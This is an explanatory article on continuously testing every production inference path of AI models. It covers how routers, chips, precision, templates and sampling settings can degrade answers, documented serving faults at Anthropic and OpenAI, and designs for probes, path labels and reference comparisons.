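# Continuous end-to-end testing of every production inference path: proposals, legal duties and evidence

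## What an inference path is and how live paths are tested

Continuous end-to-end testing of inference paths means sending test requests through every live route between customers and an AI model for as long as the model is on sale. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Inference means running those weights to produce an answer. It requires chips, software to drive them, and an address where customers can send requests. Together these form the serving stack, and one model often has several. A fault in one stack can degrade answers even when the pre-release tests still pass, as happened to the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

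Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company served its Claude models at the time on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and that customers could buy access from Anthropic, Amazon or Google. By November 2026, one new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had six sales channels, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Open-weight models spread further because their developers publish the weights, so any company can become a hosting provider, running the model on its own servers and selling access. The serving program vLLM supported one of these models, Kimi K3, on both NVIDIA and AMD chips at launch, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

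An inference path is one complete route from a user's request to the answer. Router, server pool, chip type, compiled code, numerical precision, settings, region and selling company all belong to it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, who found 23 of 29 hosting providers offering the same DeepSeek model, propose a similar unit, the "service object":

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

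Here v is the model version, p the hosting provider, π the protocol, W the usable context length, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Time matters because an endpoint, meaning an address to which software sends requests for a named model, can behave differently in December than it did in October.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel company's booking assistant needs a model to look up a flight. It sends the conversation so far, the name of a model and a few settings to an endpoint.

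A request often goes first to a router, which is software or a company that selects the server or hosting provider for each request. A router can also alter what it forwards. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one address, ignored one of its settings for reasoning effort on recent Claude models, so changing that setting had no effect on the answers. Where a request runs can also vary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, requests that enter through Amazon may run in Anthropic's primary cloud, though customers can pin them to a geography.

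The request then reaches a server pool, a group of servers with the same configuration. Pools can differ in their context window, the most text that the model can take into account at once. Services measure it in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Every message and reply in a conversation uses up some of the window, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains. Li and colleagues found that hosting providers offer different context windows for the same model, so a long document may fit at one company but not at another. Inside a pool, software spreads requests across the servers. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, vLLM scores each copy of the model by adding four times its waiting requests to its running requests, then sends the new request to the copy with the lowest score. Two identical requests sent a second apart can therefore go to different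 machines.

Before the model can run, the server has to turn the conversation into a single string of tokens. It uses a chat template, a short script that marks where each speaker's turn begins and lists the available tools. Mistakes at this step can be severe. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot AI's own service for its Kimi K2 model using the published weights. The test counted valid tool calls, which are structured requests from the model for other software to do something, such as search for flights. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 and vLLM produced 218, mainly because the prompt lacked the marker that should have opened the model's turn. After repairs to the template, vLLM produced about 1,000.

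The chips hold each number in a limited number of bits, commonly 16, and round the results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip type and on how many requests the server processes together. Quantisation reduces precision further by storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and time. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a quantised copy usually keeps the original's name. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's model-comparison site, warns that some hosting providers may serve such copies without explicit disclosure. The loss of quality can be small. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reported that the only hosting provider running DeepSeek 3.1 at 4 bits remained "quite competitive" on benchmarks.

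A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip, and engineers add kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation very fast on one type of chip. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran identical weights on the same chip with the Hugging Face library and then with vLLM. Gemma's benchmark scores did not change, and Llama's hardly did. Qwen's changed by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers attributed to vLLM's kernels.

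A small numerical difference can change the rest of a model's answer, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tracks the drift in log probability, the logarithm of that probability. A drift of 0.1 multiplies a probability by e^0.1, or about 1.1, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

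Sampling is the choice of the next token from these probabilities. Temperature controls how adventurous the choice is. If z is the model's raw score for each token and T the temperature, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

With only two candidate tokens, a 60–40 split at temperature 1 becomes roughly 69–31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely token. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 90%.

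When a customer leaves these settings blank, the serving software fills them in. Masoudian and colleagues recorded the defaults for one small Llama model:

| Serving software | Temperature | Top-p | Repetition penalty | Longest answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 20 |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.1 | no limit |

A repetition penalty above 1 makes the software less likely to repeat a token. This can hurt step-by-step reasoning, which repeats itself a good deal. Pape and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model on school mathematics problems. It scored 78.47% on the reference implementation, the trusted way of running a model against which other paths are compared, and 61.87% on Ollama. Switching off Ollama's penalty recovered 11.67 points. Default settings explain only part of the variance between serving programs.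 When Masoudian and colleagues turned sampling off and matched the settings, about 39% of the variance they had measured under default settings remained.

The model generates tokens until it produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. A parser then converts the raw text into a form that the customer's software can use, but parsers can have bugs. vLLM's parser discarded valid tool calls from Kimi K2 when their labels lacked an expected prefix. Moonshot's service avoided the problem by first cleaning up the labels in the conversation history, a step that isn't included with the downloadable weights. Returning the reply to the customer can also fail. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes how, under launch-day load, the company's gateway returned empty answers with a success code, so customers' software received no error that would trigger a retry.

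Two paths can differ without either being faulty. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public endpoints for one Llama model with a trusted copy and found that their scores varied substantially. Heavy quantisation can produce such gaps, but so can the legitimate use of a different chat template.

### Three kinds of live test

A canary prompt is a fixed prompt with a known range of good answers, which a company sends regularly through the live service. For the booking assistant, it might be a request for flights from Lisbon to Oslo on a given date, and a good answer would be any valid search with those details. The test accepts a range of answers because requiring identical wording would cause frequent false alarms. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports that models behind commercial endpoints reproduced their own output only 22.1% of the time, even at temperature zero, compared with 95.6% for models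 on local machines.

Looser checks also give varying results. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to have eight models label sentences from British manifestos 100 times each. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual hosting providers, so switching between providers cannot explain it.

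In a shadow evaluation, a company runs copies of real or realistic requests through a second configuration, whose answers no user sees, and compares the results. For example, it might copy a thousand booking requests to a new type of chip while customers keep getting answers from the old one. A regression suite is a set of tests that a company reruns to check that what worked before still works. It is broader than a handful of canary prompts and costs more to run, but it can still miss things. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic shipped a change to Claude's standing instructions in April 2026 after weeks of internal tests found no problems, and that broader tests then showed a 3% drop in quality.

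Besides a test prompt, "canary" can mean two things in this field. A canary release gives a change to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. Anthropic was already using canary releases in 2025, but they did not catch its faults that year. Canary strings are unusual sequences of characters that researchers place in benchmark files so that developers can keep those files out of training data and detect when they have leaked in.

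### The customer's door

An end-to-end test sends a request as a customer would, using the public endpoint and an ordinary account. The request passes through the same router and uses the same default settings as a customer's, and the test checks the reply. A component test checks one part, for instance by sending a finished prompt straight to the server that runs the model.

In the Kimi K2 investigation, an engineer built the prompts by hand and sent them to a lower-level address, which skipped vLLM's own template step, and most of the tool-call failures disappeared. This located the fault, but a company that tested only at that address would have seen a mostly healthy service while its customers' tool calls failed.

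Parts can also work badly in combination. Red Hat (2026) measured tool use over several turns on a stack with two main parts, vLLM and an API layer that passes requests to it and returns its replies. The old versions of both scored 44.8%. New vLLM with the old API layer scored 46.0%, old vLLM with the new API layer scored 43.6%, and the new versions of both scored 51.4%. The two small changes may be noise, but the 6.6-point gain from upgrading both is less likely to be noise, and it could not have been predicted from testing either upgrade alone.

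Inference paths also differ in who operates the stack. Amazon runs the stack behind its Bedrock service, while Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, according to Anthropic's guidance for customers choosing between them. A test of Anthropic's own servers therefore doesn't cover Bedrock, even though both services sell Claude through Amazon.

### How quickly paths multiply

A hypothetical company serves 4 models on 3 chip types, through 3 sales channels, in 5 regions, with 2 context pools for each. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 360 combinations. Adding a yes-or-no option, such as a faster service tier, would double the total to 720. A new compiler version for one chip type would affect 120 of the original 360.

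Real services offer only some of the possible combinations. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, it offered the model's fast mode on its own API, and an older tool for operating a computer worked with the model only on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Feature availability* uses tables to show which functions of its coding tool Claude Code exist on which channel. Anyone who wants to test every live path must first list the paths that exist and keep the list up to date.

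There are five main views on what should happen next. One is that the company serving the model should continuously test every live path itself, as Anthropic promised to do after its 2025 faults. Others would rather have routers, researchers and customers measure the endpoints, as OpenRouter does with *Auto Exacto*, which steers requests partly on the results of OpenRouter's own continuous benchmarks. Some engineers want proof that two paths compute the same thing, so a test of one also covers the other. A fourth view favours a legal duty on AI companies to monitor their products after launch. The fifth is that companies should disclose which software, precision and settings they use to serve a model, so customers know what they are buying.

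## Failures that testing before release missed

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering some users with nonsense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a recent optimisation had introduced kernels that computed wrong results on certain GPU configurations. The model picks each token by number, so slightly wrong numbers produced unrelated words. OpenAI posted its first notice at 11:40 p.m., said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and declared the service normal after about seven and a half hours.

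Those answers were obviously broken. Companies have needed weeks to find less obvious faults, where most requests still get good answers and the bad ones look like a model's ordinary mistakes.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three separate faults in the serving stack. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

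Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in the table are Claude models, from smallest to largest. Vertex AI is the Google Cloud service that sells access to Claude.

| Fault | Began | Models | Channels | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong server pool | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own, Bedrock, Vertex AI | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API only | Rolled back on 2 September |
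| Faulty selection of likely tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's API only | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

### Requests in the wrong pool

Anthropic had configured a pool of servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. On 5 August, its routing software began sending some ordinary, short requests to that pool, which gave worse answers to them. Anthropic does not explain why the answers were worse. The error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way software spreads requests across servers, unintentionally increased the number of short requests going to the pool. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the software misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

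About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect that many people, because each of them sends many requests. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance (1 − 0.992^45) of having at least one misrouted.

The errors clustered by user because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests usually go to the server that handled the earlier one. Some users therefore got long runs of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their public reports contradicted each other.

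The rate also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, but stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google's Vertex AI. A business using Claude through Vertex AI could have tested it thoroughly that August and found nothing wrong.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared in that context. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

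The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic identified the cause and rolled back the change. It was the most visible and the shortest of the three faults, but it still lasted eight days on Sonnet 4.

### The compiler fault, step by step

The third fault began with a repair to the code that samples tokens. Anthropic typically sets top-p at 0.99 or 0.999, so this code excludes only very unlikely tokens. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more. Finding the most likely tokens therefore means sorting numbers stored on different chips.

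In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, so it picked a less probable one. They deployed a workaround for this case before they knew the cause.

The cause was mixing two levels of numerical precision. Claude's code computed the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers. By default, Google's XLA compiler can convert some operations to 32 bits when this makes them faster. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used slightly different numbers.

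A made-up example shows how this can remove the most likely token. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4012. A second operation then keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4012. The 16-bit format cannot represent 0.4012 exactly and rounds it to about 0.4004. The most likely token is now below the threshold, so the software discards it.

By 11 August 2025, engineers had traced the December problem to this compiler setting, which was working as designed. On 26 August (25 August elsewhere in the same account), Anthropic deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the mismatch and improved the handling of tokens near the top-p limit. The engineers also removed the December workaround because the root cause appeared to be gone.

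The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. But it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

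The fault was very hard to reproduce because it depended on batch size. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on how many other customers' requests the server was handling. The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before and after the faulty one, and with whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

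Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on that model on 4 September. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same pattern and rolled that model back on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there anyway. They then switched to exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

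### Why it took weeks

Before this incident, Anthropic normally tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and its engineers made spot checks and used canary releases. The company gives several reasons why these measures were not enough.

Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were complaining about. The company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding benchmark that marks only the finished program can record a success even if the model wrote a line of nonsense and then corrected it. A programmer watching the session sees the nonsense and has to wait while the model fixes it.

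Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the conversations they needed to find or reproduce a bug.

Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random deterioration with no single cause. Anthropic had no clear way to link a complaint to a recent change. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, engineers did not immediately make the connection because the change was otherwise standard.

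These explanations come from Anthropic, the company that made the mistakes, and outsiders cannot check the percentages. But the explanations are not especially flattering, since Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and should have identified the gaps earlier.

### What customers heard, and when

Customers learned of the faults piecemeal. In an early notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic said that some Opus 4.1 requests were degraded between 17:30 UTC on 25 August and 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack and soon added that Opus 4 was also affected. The models and dates match those of the corrupted output. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often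 turn out to be unfounded, but this time Anthropic confirmed a decline lasting 56.5 hours.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on the company's status page, listed two resolved faults on 9 September, one on Sonnet 4 and one on Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The company said the first had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. It added Opus 3 to the second fault on 12 September and published its full account, including the 16% figure, on 17 September.

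The log also listed the misrouting as resolved on 9 September, before the fix had reached every platform. According to the later account, the fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI only by 16 September, and was still being rolled out to Bedrock when the company published that account. Bedrock customers' requests could therefore still have been misrouted a week after the log listed the problem as resolved, although few requests there were ever affected.

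### Claude Code in spring 2026

A second wave of complaints followed six months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes them to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and a product called Claude Cowork. The API and the inference layer were working properly. The problems were in a setting, the conversation history and the standing instructions that these products sent to the model.

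On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic had decided to accept the loss. Many users disagreed. The company added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

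The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every new message, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. The servers keep recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the text drops out of the cache and the server has to process the whole conversation again, which can be expensive. InfoQ reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of conversation who stepped away for an hour could spend a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

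Anthropic wanted to reduce the cost of the first message a user sent after leaving a Claude Code session idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. After several turns, the model would still have a record of its edits but not the reasoning behind the earlier ones. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that message started a new turn, so the model also lost its reasoning for the current task.

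Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the repeated deletions meant that requests no longer matched the cached text.

This bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that opens a new session, sends a few requests and stops would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on the servers for internal users. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to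 find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug with the newer Opus 4.7 model and access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew the code contained one.

The third change was an instruction to limit length. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic launched it on 16 April, the company told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. This instruction had passed weeks of internal tests. Engineers found the 3% drop only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. The drop appeared on one of these evaluations for both Opus 4.6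 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, the overlapping problems caused confusion. Between 26 March and 7 April, a programmer could encounter both the lower effort and the lost reasoning. Someone who tried Claude Code between 10 and 16 April would have encountered none of the three problems. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

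InfoQ describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit before researching a problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but lower effort and missing reasoning could plausibly produce both symptoms.

Other complaints are harder to judge. One Reddit user reported that the length instruction was still present after Anthropic said it had been withdrawn, and that a script to counteract it improved the results. InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five different habits at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about the length limit. Users also objected that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect, which they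 could see only in detailed logs. One of them pointed out that a person working interactively can notice and correct a drop in quality, whereas an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone sees it.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its coding tool, after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Neither the company's main product metrics nor its staff's own experience showed an obvious problem, but it assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reported that the engineers found several small faults and changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

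The team first tried to reduce the possible differences between users' setups. It moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as outside customers. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on for some users or servers, and began removing 80 more. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

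One finding was that some older machines performed slightly worse, though Tibo doesn't say how much worse. OpenAI already ran evaluations continuously, but the team noticed the difference after it began running them separately on each type of hardware. It also trained statistical models that used the hardware, server cluster, time of day, software version and other details of users' requests to predict whether they kept using Codex. The models gave the finding some support, and OpenAI took the machines out of service. The retention data are weak evidence by themselves, since people may give up on a slow machine even if its answers are just as good.

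A second fault resembled Anthropic's stray Thai characters. Codex uses constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required structure. A subtle bug in this step produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. In one example, a code explanation began in English and ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

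The way Codex handled long jobs caused other problems. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex compacts it by asking the model for a summary and starting again from that summary. More and more sessions were using compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell each time it happened in a session. Some summaries were based on earlier summaries, so the team changed the software to avoid this. Engineers also found that the model sometimes failed to edit a file, deleted it and tried to create it again. If something interrupted the model before it recreated the file, the file was lost.

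The team ruled out many suspected causes. It reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model and compared the tokens that different versions had sent over several months. It found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools and concluded that they were harmless. In evaluations on the production system, it found no problems with web search or with two months of changes to the standing instructions. The team also found that users were connecting Codex to more outside tools than before, and it recommended simpler setups.

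Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's conclusion, because a search that finds no large fault may have missed one. The search seems to have missed at least one regression. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch identifies a fault that first shipped in the command-line version of Codex on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. It came from a security measure that ran before the main program started. The fault had been in the released software for more than three months when the developer reported it to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, with a cause, a way to reproduce it and benchmarks.

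## The case for continuous testing by the company that serves the model

A customer who gets a bad answer usually can't tell which chip produced it, and an outside tester can only send requests to the public address and hope that some reach the faulty path. The company serving the model knows which paths exist, can send a request to a chosen server pool, and can withdraw a bad change. Supporters of continuous testing by that company say this makes it the natural choice to run the tests.

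Supporters of continuous testing also doubt that better testing before release would be enough. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to introducing changes into large services, says that new software and new configurations trigger most of Google's incidents. Test environments never match the live service exactly, so some defects will reach customers however careful the company is, but it can control how long those defects remain.

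### What Anthropic has promised

After its three faults in 2025, Anthropic said it already ran regular quality evaluations but would now "run them continuously on true production systems" to catch problems such as the load-balancing error. The company had also developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and had added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It did not say how often the evaluations would run, whether they would cover every chip, region and sales channel, or whether it would publish the results, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had kept the promise.

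Anthropic's promises of April 2026 followed the Claude Code faults and mostly apply when something changes. The company said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends to the model. It would also keep removing lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. Any change that might make the model less capable would get more tests, a gradual rollout and a soak period, during which staff observe the change in limited use before it spreads. More staff would also use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

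Continuous tests, unlike checks on changes, don't depend on somebody recognising that a change is risky. Anthropic's engineers regarded the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 as routine, so a rule reserving extra tests for risky changes might not have covered it.

### Listing the paths and labelling the answers

No company appears to have published a complete design for such tests, but software operations and recent research supply most of the parts.

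The design starts with an inventory of the live paths. The deployment system should generate this inventory automatically. An engineer keeping it by hand in August 2025 might easily have left out Anthropic's long-context pool, which the company had set up for a feature it had not yet launched. Anthropic's undated job advert *Software Engineer, Inference Deployment* describes a role that involves extending the dashboards that show what code is running in production and which validation each deployment passed.

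Every answer then needs a path label, an internal record of the path that produced it. Google's *Practical Alerting* describes a monitoring system that labels each measurement with the server, the group of servers and the datacentre it came from, so engineers can sort the results by any of these labels.

Without labels, averages can hide a serious local fault. Google gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Once engineers split the figures by version, the 20% failure rate is obvious.

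Labels might have exposed Anthropic's misrouting without any test prompts. The company could have counted the short requests answered by the long-context pool and raised an alarm when the count rose above zero. But someone would have had to think of that rule first. Google points out that monitoring that relies only on a system's internal measurements can detect only the failures that its engineers expected. To detect failures they didn't expect, the company has to send test requests and check the answers.

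### The reference and the prompts

The company next needs a reference implementation to compare the answers with. This might run the same weights at higher precision, with exact operations instead of fast approximations. Engineers run each test prompt on the reference many times and store the range of results.

The company has to update the reference whenever it deliberately changes the model or its instructions, or the tests will report every planned improvement as a fault. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which takes an outside user's position, also separates an initialisation stage, which records how the endpoint behaves, from a later detection stage. The reference can also be wrong. If it has the same broken chat template as the live paths, their outputs will agree and the comparison will miss the fault. Some prompts should therefore have answers that the company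 can verify independently, such as a program that must pass a set of tests.

A general benchmark makes a poor prompt set. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes tests for businesses that depend on somebody else's model, grouped by what could go wrong in their particular use. In exploratory trials across several model versions, such targeted tests revealed regressions that overall scores had missed. A serving company can start from the faults that it and its competitors have already had:

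| Test request | What counts as a pass | Earlier fault of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| A question with one obvious first word, at temperature 0 | The answer begins with that word | Anthropic's dropped tokens |
| A question in English | No characters from another script | Thai in Claude's answers, Korean in Codex's |
| A flight search using a tool | A valid call with the right cities and date | Kimi K2's lost tool calls on vLLM |
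| A coding session resumed after more than an hour | The model can still explain its earlier edits | Claude Code's deleted reasoning |
| A conversation long enough for two summaries | Facts from the beginning survive | Codex's repeated compaction |
| A request with all settings left blank | Results match those with the documented defaults | Ollama's repetition penalty |

The resumed session takes over an hour to run, which may be one reason why tests like it are rare.

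### Three ways to mark an answer

An exact check is a short program that accepts or rejects the answer. For the booking assistant, it would compare the two cities and the date in the tool call with the expected values. GitHub, which offers several companies' models in its Copilot coding assistant, uses a harder version with about 100 software projects that pass their own tests. Its engineers break the code, ask a model to repair it, and run the tests again. The results of exact checks are hard to dispute, but the checks miss any fault that doesn't affect the item they examine.

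GitHub also tests models on more than 1,000 technical questions. A program can mark the simple true-or-false ones, while a second language model marks the more complex answers. GitHub chooses a marking model known to perform well and routinely audits its marks. A serving company that does the same should run the marking model on the reference implementation, because a fault in the live paths could otherwise corrupt both the answers and the marks.

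A probability-based check looks at the numbers behind the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token of output and record the log probabilities of the possible tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test uses each token's average. Adapted for a serving company, the comparison for a token i would be

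Δ(i) = | average log p(i) on the live path − average log p(i) on the reference |

If the reference gives "Oslo" a probability of about 0.60 and the live path gives it 0.54, then Δ is ln(0.60/0.54), or about 0.105. No customer would notice this difference from one answer, and a graded check might need a great many answers to find it. Using log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning, a very small change to the weights, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. They designed the test for outsiders, who depend on the endpoint to return log probabilities, but the serving company can read them directly.

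Such a sensitive test will also react to harmless changes, such as a new kernel that may shift the numbers without making any answer worse. It can also miss serious faults that occur after the model has calculated its probabilities. Anthropic's approximate top-k dropped the most likely token during sampling, so the log probabilities might have looked normal. The test can miss faults in the parser too, because the parser runs after sampling. A sensible arrangement would use log probabilities as a frequent, cheap warning, and exact and graded checks to find out whether customers are getting worse answers.

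### Why a company needs two kinds of probe

Google's tool for testing services from outside, Prober, sends a request and checks that the reply has the expected contents. Google runs it against both a public address and the servers in each datacentre behind the load balancer. If one datacentre fails but the public address works, the fault is local and customers are still getting answers. If only the public address fails, the fault is somewhere between that address and the datacentres.

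An AI company can do the same, with some probes pinned to one path and others entering through the normal router like a customer's request. Pinning ensures that rarely used paths are tested often enough. If a path handles one request in 200 and the company sends a probe every five minutes, or 288 a day, only one or two probes a day would reach that path through the router on average, compared with all 288 if they were pinned to it.

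But pinned probes skip the router, so they can't show whether it routes requests correctly. In August 2025, each of Anthropic's pools may have given good answers to the requests it was built for. If so, pinned tests using those requests would have passed. Only a short request sent through the router could have been misrouted. Probes through the router also cover the default settings and any layers between the customer and the model. For stacks with a separate API layer, Red Hat recommends running a tool-use benchmark through the whole stack, running it again with direct calls to the inference server, and comparing the scores. A gap suggests that something is being lost along the way.

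Both routed and pinned probes can miss faults if the company sends them in the wrong way. With sticky routing, a probe that continues an old conversation will probably return to the same server. Most routed probes should therefore start new conversations, from varied accounts and regions, while a few continue for a long time to test what a customer stuck on one server would see. Pinned probes should go to servers that are also handling customers' requests. Anthropic's top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so an idle test machine might never have shown it. Test accounts also need the same feature flags and priority as ordinary accounts, so that their requests are handled in the same way as customers' requests.

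### Canary releases and regression suites

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing changes to an application's prompts with a canary release to 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and monitoring response times, error rates and user feedback. It recommends rolling back immediately if the results get worse.

Anthropic used canary releases in 2025 and still missed its faults, perhaps partly because of what such releases usually measure. Google prefers to measure response codes and speed for an ordinary web service, but a language model can return nonsense quickly and with a success code. A canary release of new serving software therefore also needs tests of output quality.

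Google also advises against judging a change by comparing the service before and after it. People use a service differently at weekends, for example, so a Monday release may look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the software. Comparing the canary group with a control group over the same period is safer. Google strongly recommends running only one canary release at a time, because overlapping releases can distort each other's results. Anthropic's three faults of August 2025 overlapped in a similar way.

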